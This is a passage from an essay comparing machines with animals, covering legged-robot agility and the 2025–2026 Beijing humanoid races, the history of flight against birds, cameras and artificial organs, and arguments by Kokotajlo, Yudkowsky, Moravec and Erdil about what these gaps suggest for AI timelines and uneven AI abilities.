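Animals therefore had some better parts, and Burden and colleagues accept that these explain some of the gap. To argue that they do not explain most of it, the team imagined a cyborg with the best parts of animals and robots. It would burn fat, have a carbon-fibre frame, move with muscles, carry sensors all over its body and send signals through fast cables to an enormous neural network. The team asked whether roboticists could make it run as well as an animal.

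Nobody can build such a creature, but a simulated version could be even better than the real one. Its frame would never break, its joints would produce whatever torque the controller asked for, and the controller would know the exact state of the body and the ground. Even then, the team wrote, "we suspect" that it would not approach the agility or robustness of real animals. They concluded by elimination that the problem was integration, meaning how to build and control a good whole from good parts. They named four obstacles:

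1. **Poor measures.** Engineers improve a design by testing it against a target, and there are few agreed measures of agility or robustness.
2. **Trade-offs.** Improving one part can make another worse. HAMR-Jr, a robot small enough to fit on a penny, sprints as fast as a cheetah for its size but copes badly with bumps and sideways movement, according to CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why*.
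3. **Emergence.** Parts that work together can behave in ways that none of them does alone, and engineers often discover this only after assembling them.
4. **Too many combinations.** The number of possible bodies and control programs is so large that nobody can try them all.

The cyborg argument depends on expert judgement. The team pointed out that someone could run the simulation, but did not run it. Burden also concedes an exception for distance travelled without refuelling, where fat alone gives the animal its lead. That lead disappears once the robot can stop at a petrol station or a socket, so the result depends on the measure, as it did in the comparison between the butterfly and the airliner.

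A more serious weakness is that "integration" is such a broad category. The control comparison includes the number of neurons and the timing of signals, but not the quality of the control program. If animals run well mainly because evolution and practice have given them excellent control, that could be called a better part, but Burden and colleagues count it as better integration. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on where they drew the boundaries. Even if this objection is right, tests of separate parts did not predict how well the whole would run. The same may be true of an AI system that does most steps of a job well and one step badly.

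### Two half-marathons in Beijing

The robots soon got much faster. In April 2025, a year after the study appeared, Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots. Only six of the 21 entrants finished, and some fell over or lay down at the start. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, with three battery changes.

A year later, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) compares this with the human record of 57:20, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set the month before. The winning robot's average speed had risen from 2.2 to 7.0 metres per second, compared with Kiplimo's 6.1.

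Lightning steered itself. Another Lightning, under remote control, finished first in 48:19, but the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, for an adjusted time of 57:59. About 40% of the teams entered robots that navigated without human help.

The course was much easier than open country. The robots followed the same route as about 12,000 human runners, but in separate lanes. Even so, Lightning hit a barricade and fell near the finish of its record-breaking run. Few human runners make that mistake, and staff had to help the robot up. Another robot fell at the starting line.

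Part of the improvement came from better hardware. Lightning's legs are about 95 cm long, modelled on those of elite runners, and its motors are liquid-cooled. Honor engineer Du Xiaodi singled out both features in Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Cooling is not one of the five parts in the 2024 comparison, although Burden and colleagues mention heat as a limit on motors and muscles. The omission matters because an argument by elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete.

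### What robots have overtaken

Sprinting followed in August 2026, at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. A Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Its 2025 time was 21.50 seconds (Smith, 2026, *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time*). The best 400-metre time for large robots fell from 1:28.03 to 38.15 seconds in a year (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026, *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on*), compared with a human record of about 43 seconds.

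The sprinting robots could not stop, however, and ran into a padded wall at full speed. Some left on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). Agility also includes stopping and turning, and people can do both.

Robots have therefore overtaken people in one part of agility, running speed on a flat, prepared course. They have not overtaken animals in general, because people are slow for their size. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics*, give a formula that biologists fitted to the top speeds of animals:

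top speed = 25.5 × *m*^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 × *m*^−0.6))

Here *m* is body mass in kilograms and the speed is in kilometres per hour. For a 70 kg animal, the formula gives 63 km/h, or 17.5 metres per second. Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 over its 100 metres. Its top speed was higher, but probably still well short of what a typical 70 kg mammal can reach.

Robots are still less robust than people. At the same games, the team that won the 400 metres also won the 400-metre obstacle race, but took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, more than six times as long as on the flat. The robots' lead developer, Guo Yijie, said the hardest part was controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceived around it (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). Guo called falls normal and said the team trains its robots to get up again quickly. That is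 progress since 2025, but the robots still fall more often than a good human runner.

Range has improved less visibly. A half-marathon is a third of the distance Ranger walked, and Raibo2, a four-legged robot, has completed a full marathon. Exceptional human athletes run hundreds of kilometres over several days, eating along the way and often crossing rough ground. Better batteries would improve range more than either of the other axes.

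### A faster robot with similar motors

A four-legged robot called BP2 provides a cleaner test of the integration explanation than the Beijing races, where teams changed legs, cooling, software and training data together. Tao and colleagues built BP2 to run fast without much stronger motors, and it reached 10.74 metres per second outdoors. At top speed, the motors of its two hind legs peaked at 1,620 and 1,765 watts. HOUND, which held the previous speed record for an electric four-legged robot, had a reported peak motor power of about 1,706 watts but ran at 6.5 metres per second.

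The idea came from two pendulum clocks. In 1665 the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens noticed that clocks hanging from the same beam fell into step, because each moved the beam slightly and the beam moved the other. Tao and colleagues treat a running robot in much the same way, with the legs as the pendulums and the trunk as the beam. In their equations, the pendulums' effect on each other is proportional to 1 ÷ (*R* + 2), where *R* is the mass of the beam divided by the mass of one pendulum. Pendulums that are heavier relative to the beam therefore affect each other more.

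This runs against the usual practice of making robot legs as light as possible. A light leg is easier to swing and control, but a heavier one can pass useful forces through the trunk to the other legs. The team calculated that at 10 metres per second, switching the thigh from swinging backward to swinging forward takes about 250 newton-metres of torque at the hip, 2.5 times what the motor can produce. Forces from the rest of the moving body make up much of the difference. Cheetahs and greyhounds also have fairly heavy legs.

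The team then had a computer program choose the robot's dimensions and movements together, instead of designing the body first and the stride afterwards. Burden and colleagues had recommended this kind of design work, and the result is good evidence for their explanation, though it did not come from a controlled experiment. BP2 also has springs in its legs and cleats on its feet, which may account for some of its extra speed.

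BP2 is still slower than animals of its size. The formula gives 16.6 metres per second for its weight of 36 kg. BP2 reached about 65% of that speed outdoors and about 80% (13.2 metres per second) on a treadmill.

BP2's abilities are uneven even within a single sprint. It ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, compared with 11.2 for a professional sprinter and 16.1 for untrained adults. But over the first five metres it accelerated more slowly than the untrained adults. After that it stayed close to its top speed until the finish, whereas people tire. Heat limits how long it can sprint. It could stay above 10 metres per second for 86 seconds, while its hottest hip joint warmed by about 1.8°C per second. The analysis covers only straight-line running, and the team leaves turning for later work.

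### The machine that jumped 33 metres

Two years before the 2024 study appeared, a robot built by Elliot Hawkes and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had jumped about 32.9 metres, more than 14 times as high as any animal, according to Quanta Magazine's *Record-Breaking Robot Highlights How Animals Excel at Jumping*. Lifting a kilogram to that height takes at least 320 joules, compared with about 23 to lift it to the height of the best animal jump.

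Many animals also use springs. A grasshopper's muscles slowly load springs in its hind legs, which then release the energy much faster than muscle could. But a muscle can load a spring with only one contraction, because the spring gives the energy back when the muscle lengthens. The machine has a latch that holds the spring between turns of a crank, so the energy from many turns adds up. Its spring also stores about twice as much energy as a biological one. Evolution never produced a muscle that could build up energy in a spring over many contractions. Greg Sutton, who studies jumping at the University of Lincoln, points out that muscle has changed little between insects and humans.

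Burden and colleagues wrote in 2024 that animals jump higher than legged robots of similar mass. Their comparison covered specialised jumpers and runners adapted to jump, but excluded technologies that nobody had built into a self-powered runner. The Santa Barbara machine is a spring-loaded device that does not run, so their claim and its higher jump can both be true. But the exclusion affects the result, because it removes a machine that outjumped animals after its designers gave up nearly everything else animals do.

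The claim about legged robots may now be out of date as well. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra cleared 3.4 metres in the standing high jump at the 2026 games. The human record is 2.45 metres, with a run-up. Bar heights include the height of the jumper's body, so they are not directly comparable with the 32.9 metres. If the robot's centre of mass starts about a metre above the ground, it has to rise by more than two metres, whereas an average person manages about half a metre. Robots have clearly overtaken people at high jumping, but perhaps not every animal of the same mass, since pumas can weigh as much as a person and are often credited with even higher leaps.

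Animals seldom need to jump straight up. A frog escaping a predator usually jumps forward at a low angle, and most frogs fold their legs in mid-air so they can jump again as soon as they land. The Santa Barbara machine needed several minutes of winding before its record jump.

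## How long gaps have lasted in past technologies

Humanoid robots went from running half-marathons much slower than humans to running them faster in a year, but no airliner is yet as efficient as an albatross. Flight has the best-dated record of gaps between technology and biology, because aviators have logged their speeds and distances since the Wright brothers' first powered flights on 17 December 1903. There are a few more cases in cameras and artificial organs.

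### Flight since 1903

The table compares each machine with the best bird known today. The last column counts years from the first powered flight.

| Ability | Best known bird | First machine ahead of it | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load carried | Large eagle, a few kilograms | Wright Flyer, carrying its pilot (1903) | 0 |
| Speed in level flight | Common swift, 111.5 km/h | Blériot monoplane, 111.8 km/h (April 1911) | 7 |
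| Speed in a dive | Peregrine falcon, over 320 km/h | Nieuport-Delage racer, 330 km/h in level flight (September 1921) | 18 |
| Non-stop distance | Bar-tailed godwit, about 13,560 km | Lockheed Neptune, 18,084 km (October 1946) | 43 |
| Time in the air | Common swift, 10 months | None; the Zephyr drone reached 67 days (April 2025) | Over 120, still open |
| Energy used to carry a kilogram one metre | Wandering albatross | None of the nine that AI Impacts compared | Over 120, still open |

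Aircraft took longer to match birds at carrying loads if the load is measured relative to the carrier's own weight. The Wright Flyer's pilot weighed about a quarter as much as the empty machine, whereas a harpy eagle can reportedly lift more than three-quarters of its own weight. Aircraft had passed the eagle by 1927, when Charles Lindbergh's Spirit of St. Louis left New York for Paris with a load about 1.4 times its empty weight, nearly all of it fuel.

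The date when aircraft overtook birds in distance depends on how well people have measured the birds' flights. Around 1927, *Man Outdoes the Birds*, an item in a Utah newspaper, compared Lindbergh's 5,809 km flight with the longest bird flight then known, a plover's journey of 2,400 miles (about 3,900 km) from the Aleutian Islands to Hawaii. Nobody could follow a bird across an ocean then, but eighty years later researchers tracked a godwit called E7 as it flew 11,680 km from Alaska to New Zealand in just over eight days, as Science News' *Avian airlines* reports. The juvenile that reached Tasmania in 2022 flew even further.

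The newspaper was therefore about 20 years early. In November 1945 an American B-29 bomber flew 12,740 km in a straight line, more than E7 but less than the juvenile. The machine that finally beat both was a US Navy aircraft nicknamed the Truculent Turtle, which flew from Perth in Australia to Columbus, Ohio, in 55 hours and 17 minutes, according to the newspaper caption *Break World's Non-Stop Record*. (A Japanese crew had covered 16,435 km in 1944, but by flying round a circuit.)

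Better measurements of birds would hardly change the date when aircraft became faster than them. Some books credit another species, the white-throated needletail, with 169 km/h, though nobody has verified it. If that figure is right, aircraft overtook birds in July 1912 instead of April 1911. A 50% higher bird speed delays the date by only 15 months because aircraft were getting faster so quickly.

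Machines are furthest behind birds in time aloft. In *Annual 10-Month Aerial Life Phase in the Common Swift Apus apus*, Hedenström, Norevik and colleagues (2016) fitted swifts with tiny data loggers and found that they spend the ten months between breeding seasons almost entirely in the air. Most landed briefly on some nights. Three of the 13 tracked birds never landed, according to Audubon's *The Common Swift Is the New Record Holder for Longest Uninterrupted Flight*.

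The machine record for continuous flight is held by Zephyr, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft. It took off from Kenya in February 2025 and stayed in the stratosphere for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes (AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight* (2025)), less than a quarter of the swift's time. The previous record was set in 1959 by two pilots who kept a Cessna up for almost 65 days over Nevada by hauling up fuel and food from a moving truck. The record rose by little more than two days in 66 years, although hardly anyone was trying to break it for most of that time.

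Other gaps can't be measured by a single number. Small birds fly through dense branches and land on twigs, which aeroplanes cannot do and drones do only in limited ways. In 2021 a drone from the University of Zurich flew through unfamiliar woods at up to 40 km/h, so the gap in flying through obstacles is narrowing. Flight at insect size has been harder. Harvard's RoboBee, which weighs about a quarter of a gram, first flew without a power cable in 2019, for less than a second. No aircraft can regrow a damaged wing surface the way a bird replaces its feathers.

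### Cameras and artificial organs

Photography is about 200 years old, and within its first 60 years cameras overtook the eye in some respects. In 1878 Eadweard Muybridge photographed a galloping horse with all four feet off the ground, which happens too fast for people to see. Five years later the astronomer Andrew Common made a long exposure of the Orion Nebula that recorded stars too faint to see through the same telescope. It could record them because a photographic plate, unlike an eye, can add up light for an hour.

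The eye has remained better than image sensors at handling bright and dark areas together. Skorka and Joseph (2011), in *Toward a digital camera to rival the human eye*, rated 24 sensors, assuming a perfect lens for each. Overall, the sensors fell short of the eye by 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 40 to 30,000. Their greatest weaknesses were dynamic range (the span between the darkest and brightest tones they can record) and performance in dim light. Skorka and Joseph suspected that the flat layout of most sensors was partly to blame, since the retina has several layers, and recommended stacking the electronics vertically.

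Manufacturers soon sold stacked sensors, and dynamic range has improved. But photographers still complain that a sunset over a canyon comes out with a white sky or a black cliff, as Fstoppers' *Why Cameras Still Cannot See What Your Eyes See* describes. The comparison slightly favors the eye, because the eye adjusts as a person looks from the sky to the rocks, while a camera has to capture both at once.

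Scientific American's *Designing Cameras That Work Like Eyes* partly attributes the eye's advantage over cameras to its light-sensitive cells, each of which constantly adjusts its own exposure. Many cameras instead take several pictures in quick succession and merge them. This works for landscapes but fails when something moves quickly between shots, so the gap has closed only for some subjects.

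Artificial organs are newer, but they also show that a machine can do an organ's main job decades before it can replace the organ. Willem Kolff treated his first patient with a dialysis machine in 1943. More than 80 years later, millions of people depend on dialysis and still need a machine outside the body, usually several times a week. John Gibbon's heart-lung machine kept a patient alive during surgery in 1953. In 1982, Barney Clark received an artificial heart that was meant to be permanent, and he lived for 112 days. Surgeons now mostly use artificial hearts to keep patients alive until a transplant.

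### How gaps end, and why some do not

Aircraft overtook birds in speed mainly because engines became more powerful, but progress was uneven. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the official speed record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it by 310 mph, equal to 19 years of progress at the old rate. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year. The current record for a crewed jet, about 32 times the speed of a swift, has stood since 1976. Few customers want faster aircraft, though engineers know how to build them and rocket planes have flown at twice the record speed.

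People can also make a gap unimportant by changing the surroundings. A godwit can take off from mud, but the Wright brothers laid a wooden rail on the sand for their first powered flights, and airports have since provided longer and harder surfaces. Roads did the same for wheels, which cope badly with rough ground. Photographers use flash and studio lights to reduce contrast that their cameras cannot handle. The weakness remains in all these cases and matters again wherever nobody has made such changes. Armies and rescue services therefore use helicopters, which cost more to run than aeroplanes of similar capacity but can land in a field.

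Some gaps persist because closing them would earn nobody any money. An airliner that could perch on a cliff would sell no more tickets.

A gap may persist because it is hard to close or because nobody wants to close it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. Spending on workarounds is a useful clue. If people pay heavily for a substitute, they would probably pay for a solution too, so the lack of one suggests that the problem is hard. The table applies this reasoning to the gaps above. The last column is a judgement, and some entries are debatable.

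| Gap | What people pay for | Why it probably persists |
|---|---|---|
| Months in the air | Satellites and high-altitude drones | Difficulty: light batteries must last through every night |
| An albatross's efficiency | Aviation fuel | Mostly lack of demand for slow travel |
| Perching on a branch | Landing pads | Mostly lack of demand |
| Flying through clutter | Drones for inspection, rescue and war | Difficulty, now shrinking |
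| Flight at insect size | Research | Difficulty: small motors and batteries perform poorly |
| Self-repair | Mechanics and inspections | Difficulty, though mechanics are a good substitute |
| Bright and dark in one exposure | Lighting and software that merges pictures | Difficulty, with partial workarounds |
| A kidney that fits inside the body | Dialysis and transplants | Difficulty |

Efficiency is the least obvious case, because airlines spend enormous sums on fuel and want to use less. Airliners are still less efficient than the albatross, partly because their customers have chosen speed. Machines can already soar, and in January 2003 two pilots flew a glider 3,009 km along the Andes in about 15 hours, using rising air instead of an engine. But they averaged 200 km/h, and most passengers prefer to arrive sooner. They also had to follow the wind, which would prevent an airline from keeping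 to a timetable.

A self-healing wing would save airlines money they now spend on inspections and on keeping aircraft in hangars for repair. Some materials can seal small cracks, but nobody can make a wing that rebuilds itself as bone does. This gap has lasted through a century of demand, so it is better evidence of technical difficulty than the lack of airliners that can perch.

### Engine power and the date of the first flight

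In the 1890s, birds could do many things that machines could not. In his January 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a list of those things would have helped anyone predict when flight would arrive. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was mainly interested in how soon transformative AI might come.

Kokotajlo imagines an argument between two forecasters. Shorty says the key variables are an engine's power and weight, and that people will fly within a few years of building engines with as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, that birds flap while the proposed machines have propellers, and that evolution needed a vast number of generations to get flight right.

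An assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected the power and weight of historical engines. Their power per kilogram rose over time, and the first aeroplane flew at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it.

Kokotajlo explains that the data are incomplete. Nanjajjar could not find a power or a weight for many early engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of an entire locomotive, which understates the engine's power-to-weight ratio, perhaps by half. The figure for muscle comes from one species of bird, but Kokotajlo thought the graph would look much the same even if the true average were twice or half as high.

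A short calculation shows why there was a threshold at all. An aircraft in level flight needs:

power ÷ total mass = *g* × speed ÷ (glide ratio × propeller efficiency)

The Wright Flyer flew at about 14 metres per second. If its glide ratio was about 7 and its propellers were about 75% efficient, it needed 26 watts per kilogram of aircraft, engine and pilot. For a total mass of about 340 kg, that comes to 8.9 kilowatts, almost exactly what its 12-horsepower engine delivered. The engine weighed roughly 80 kg, so it produced about 110 watts per kilogram.

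If the Wrights' engine had produced 55 watts per kilogram, half its actual figure, it would have had to weigh about 230 kg, nearly three times as much, to lift the same airframe and pilot plus its own extra weight. Below 26 watts per kilogram, no engine of any size would have been powerful enough, because each added kilogram would have needed more power than it supplied.

But the threshold also depends on the airframe. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel, although Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces only about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle. The aircraft could fly on so little power because it was slow and had huge, very light wings. A better design can therefore make up for a weak engine, and flight did not strictly require matching bird muscle. The aircraft's materials did not exist in 1903, however, so the example doesn't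 overturn Kokotajlo's account of when flight arrived.

A good engine was also not enough. Samuel Langley had more money than the Wrights, an earlier start, and an engine with nearly four times as much power per kilogram, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903, nine days before they flew. The Wrights had spent years on control, practising with kites and gliders before they added a motor. Langley's failure fits Kokotajlo's distinction quite well, because skill decided who flew first, but two well-equipped teams were trying within the same fortnight.

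The harder problem for the argument is hindsight. Kokotajlo picked engine power before he had seen the data, but he already knew that aeroplanes had worked. One reader offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. A forecaster could have named temperature as a key variable, and experiments have been hotter than the centre of the sun for decades, but controlling the hot gas well enough to run a power station has proved much harder. Another reader pointed out that flight has evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has evolved once, so flight may be an easier problem.

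Kokotajlo argued that much stronger engines would allow very crude aircraft designs, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. He withdrew the example after readers pointed out that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft upright. More power does make flight easier, but someone would still have had to solve the control problem for his design.

### A test for missing abilities

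For AI, Kokotajlo suggested that the key variables might be a network's size and how long it trains. He estimated that the largest network at the time was a thousandth the size of a human brain. His milestone was a network as large as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime.

He thought the brain's complexity was almost no evidence about whether such a network would be enough. Evolution could not easily make a brain ten times larger, which would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. It also could not easily make childhood ten times longer, because predators and accidents would kill too many children. Evolution would therefore produce a compact brain full of special tricks even if a larger, simpler one would work just as well.

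So it is not enough to name something that brains have and AI lacks. Kokotajlo argues that a sceptic must show two things about the missing property:

1. Transformative AI probably needs it.
2. Researchers will probably not obtain it soon after the key variables are in place.

Aeroplanes never needed a bird's efficiency or its ability to soar or take off from rough ground. They did need control, but this wasn't difficult enough to leave a long gap, because the Wrights solved it within a few years, using kites and gliders, before they added a motor.

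Kokotajlo's example is learning from little data. The weak argument is that people need far fewer examples than AI does, so transformative AI must be distant. The better version is that AI will need this ability for jobs such as running a company or leading an army, where experience is scarce and mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers have also tried for decades to make AI learn from less data, and networks improve too slowly as they grow for size alone to close the gap. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but did not accept it. He had not checked its claims, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about efficiency and control in flight. Later in 2021, EfficientZero learned to play Atari games well from about two hours of play per game, so at least one part of the gap was easier to close than decades of failure had suggested.

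If a machine can do valuable work without some property, its makers have little reason to add it, and the property may stay missing indefinitely. Nearly everything on Kokotajlo's list of things aeroplanes never needed is still missing from most aeroplanes. His argument is therefore a reason to expect powerful AI sooner and to expect it to have gaps.

Which abilities are needed also depends on the job. Glider pilots rely on soaring, which airlines have no use for. Similarly, AI could transform the economy without an ability that a particular hospital or court might need. Passing or failing the test for one purpose is therefore little evidence of the result for the other.

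Kokotajlo called the history of flight weak evidence about AI. He wanted a more thorough study of other machines with biological counterparts to see whether flight was typical.

### General flight and bird jobs

A commenter in a 2011 online discussion of AI took the opposite lesson from aircraft. The commenter wrote that people had never gone from no artificial flight to machines that were better than birds in general: "All we got are expert flight systems, no general flight systems." An eagle can snatch prey from a mountainside or from under water, and no aircraft can do both and also cross an ocean.

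When pressed for figures, the commenter compared the harpy eagle, which lifts three-quarters of its weight, with a freight version of the Boeing 747 whose maximum take-off weight is almost double its empty weight. The freighter can therefore carry nearly its own weight in fuel and cargo, so it outperforms the eagle even on this measure. The point about manoeuvrability was stronger and still largely holds.

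Comparing each aircraft with birds as a group is slightly unfair, though, because birds are specialists too. A godwit can cross the Pacific but cannot hover at a flower like a hummingbird, which cannot make that crossing. Helicopters, gliders, airliners and small drones together cover a wide range of flying. But no aircraft has the full set of abilities that even a specialised bird needs to stay alive, including finding food and healing its injuries.

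In November 2022 the writer Alexey Guzey parodied this kind of objection. He complained that after more than a century of "artificial flight" no machine could throw a goat off a cliff and eat it, as an eagle can, or push rival eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick. He concluded that bird jobs such as carrying messages were safe, and that birds could protect themselves further by investing in their children's education. GPT-3 wrote parts of the essay, and some of its facts are wrong. One error is the claim that birds use orders of magnitude less energy than planes to lift the same mass, but the best bird is only 2 to 8 times as energy-efficient as the best machine at carrying mass over a distance.

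The joke works because every gap in it is real, yet none has stopped aircraft from changing the world. One reader replied that engineers could probably build a machine that dragged goats off cliffs and digested them for fuel, but nobody would see the point. But Guzey chose abilities that no customer wants. The parody would be less funny if it mentioned landing without a runway or repairing a cracked wing, because people spend a lot of money coping with those weaknesses.

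The US Army closed its messenger pigeon service in 1957, largely because radio had become good enough. A radio cannot fly, see or find its way home, but it could do the job the army needed, which was delivering messages. Comparing the flying abilities of machines and pigeons would therefore have missed how the pigeons came to be replaced.

### What a proper dataset would need

There appears to be no systematic dataset of how long gaps between machines and organisms last. AI Impacts planned to collect much of the information in 2019 but has not published it. The dates above come from one well-documented technology and a few scattered cases, so they cannot support an average or a forecast. A useful dataset would need:

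- a list of abilities that its compilers fix before they look at the results, including organs that nobody has managed to replace
- one measure for each ability, and a record of how the answer changes under other reasonable measures
- a rule for when to start counting, such as the first serious attempt or the first machine that works at all
- the best performance of the organism, with a note of how well anyone has measured it
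- an estimate of how much people have spent on closing the gap
- the gaps that are still open, with their length so far

Leaving out the gaps that are still open would badly distort the results. In the flight table, aircraft closed the gaps in level speed, diving speed and distance after 7, 18 and 43 years, an average of about 23. That average excludes the gaps in time aloft and efficiency, which have been open for more than 120 years. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they have standard methods for including those patients.

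The dataset should also be used to test whether gaps stay the same size over time. Critics of Cotra's AI forecast raised this question about Christiano's table of machines and organs. If engineers typically trail nature by a steady factor, the same comparisons for 1950 or 2000 should show a similar gap, and different technologies should improve at similar rates.

The gaps between aircraft and birds have changed over time, faster for speed than for efficiency. In 1903 the Wright Flyer's airspeed was about half that of a swift, and by 1976 the fastest jet was 32 times as fast as the bird. By AI Impacts' central estimates, the albatross was about 52 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer at moving mass, 13 times as efficient as the Vickers Vimy that crossed the Atlantic in 1919, and 3.6 times as efficient as the Boeing 747-400, which entered service in 1989. AI Impacts did not choose these aircraft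 as the most efficient of their day, so the trend is rough. Still, a forecaster who assumed in 1903 that the efficiency gap would stay the same would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten by 1989.

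## Why a partial copy comes out uneven, and whether that carries over to AI

Albatrosses and airliners are good at different things because evolution and engineers arrive at designs in different ways. In evolution, offspring differ slightly from their parents, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. Every intermediate version has to survive and breed, so a change that would help only after ten harmful steps almost never happens. Engineers can let a prototype crash and start again with a part from another industry.

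Organisms must also grow, heal and feed themselves, which limits their materials and shapes in ways that aircraft designers can ignore. Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving offspring, while airlines pay for aircraft that move passengers.

Different materials also make different tasks easy. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue about forecasting. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must recognise a face in no more than about 100 consecutive steps. It makes up for this by using billions of neurons at once. A computer chip can perform billions of steps one after another, so it easily handles long chains of exact steps that are very hard for a brain, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers.

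Evolution gets close to perfection in places. Yudkowsky points to ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use to carry energy. It may be almost 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and nearly all life depends on it. He estimates that the brain, by contrast, computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows. That theoretical minimum leaves out most of the energy needed to work quickly, reliably and over long distances, so a fairer comparison would show a smaller gap.

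### The shapes of 1,139 bird wings

If natural selection had made every organ as good as possible at its most obvious job, a machine could beat it only by using better materials or more energy. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, tested this idea on birds. They collected images of 1,139 outstretched wings from 36 of the 41 living orders of birds and worked in four steps:

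1. They traced each wing's outline and described it with a formula.
2. They varied the formula to produce a grid of 506 possible wings, extending 20% beyond the range found in nature, and discarded 75 whose outlines crossed themselves.
3. They scored the remaining shapes on four measures linked to cheap flight, tight turning, sudden changes of direction, and lift or drag at the wingtip.
4. They placed the real wings on the resulting map and measured how far each was from the best shape for its owner's style of flight.

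The team therefore calculated the best shapes rather than assuming that birds already had them. Birds that hunt insects in the air were on average more than 90% similar to the best shape for that job, and hovering birds did even better. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers were only about 65% similar to the best shape for energy-efficient flight. Many birds, mostly perching birds, fell short on every measure and combination the team tried.

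Albatrosses are the most efficient flyers in the comparison with airliners, so their low score is surprising. Walters and colleagues suggest that longer, thinner wings would make it too hard to take off and land without wind, and an albatross has to land to nest. It also has to turn often to draw energy from the wind. The German glider *eta*, which takes off from a runway, has much longer, thinner wings. Its aspect ratio (wingspan squared divided by wing area) is about 51, compared with about 15 for a wandering albatross.

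Most birds' wings were good for tight turning, but not the best. There seemed to be a threshold of manoeuvrability beyond which wings improved little. Birds with more demanding ways of flying came closer to the best shapes. Some hawkmoths, which hover at flowers as hummingbirds do, have wings shaped like a hummingbird's, although insects and birds evolved wings separately. *Hummingbird and Hawkmoth Wing Shape* treats this as a possible case of two lineages arriving at the same good design.

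There are reasons to be cautious about the 65% figure. Thinner wings always score higher for low-energy flight in this study, so the best shape is the thinnest one in the grid, and a larger grid would have given albatrosses lower scores. The study also leaves out body size and flapping, and it probably underrates vultures and condors, whose spread wingtip feathers reduce drag. The title of the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* is stronger than the paper's wording, "many, but not all".

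Even so, the results help explain why machines overtake organisms so unevenly. Organisms are close to the best possible design in some respects and far from it in others. Other things being equal, engineers should catch up soonest where selection pressure has been weakest.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec applied much the same reasoning to the mind. He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. For example, choosing a chess move is easier for a robot than picking up the piece.

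Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement had been evolving for about a billion years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are therefore superb at seeing and walking, which feel easy, and mediocre at reasoning, which feels hard. An engineer who builds both kinds of skill from scratch will match people at reasoning first.

A skill's age cannot fully explain how hard it is for machines to match. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that communication between animals is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil proposes that a skill is hard to match only if it is old and has mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Communicating well brings little advantage to an animal whose neighbours communicate badly, so natural selection did little to improve communication until human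 culture took off.

Erdil also works out what evolution could have put into the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or about 750 megabytes at two bits each (he gives 400). A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Genes therefore cannot specify the strength of every connection. They can specify the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and the rest has to come from experience.

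Erdil then compared how brains and machines learn. If a brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, it performs 10^23 to 10^25 in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. He judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least that much computation in training, and far more data than a person ever sees. If their learning methods had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. He concluded that the brain has better methods only for some tasks, mainly the old and vital ones.

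He therefore predicted that the wider the gap between typical people and the best at a task, after equal training, the sooner AI should take it over. His reasoning was that natural selection tends to leave little variation in abilities it has strongly favoured. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. He expected AI to take over mathematics, software, some kinds of art and parts of management before plumbing, surgery and car repair.

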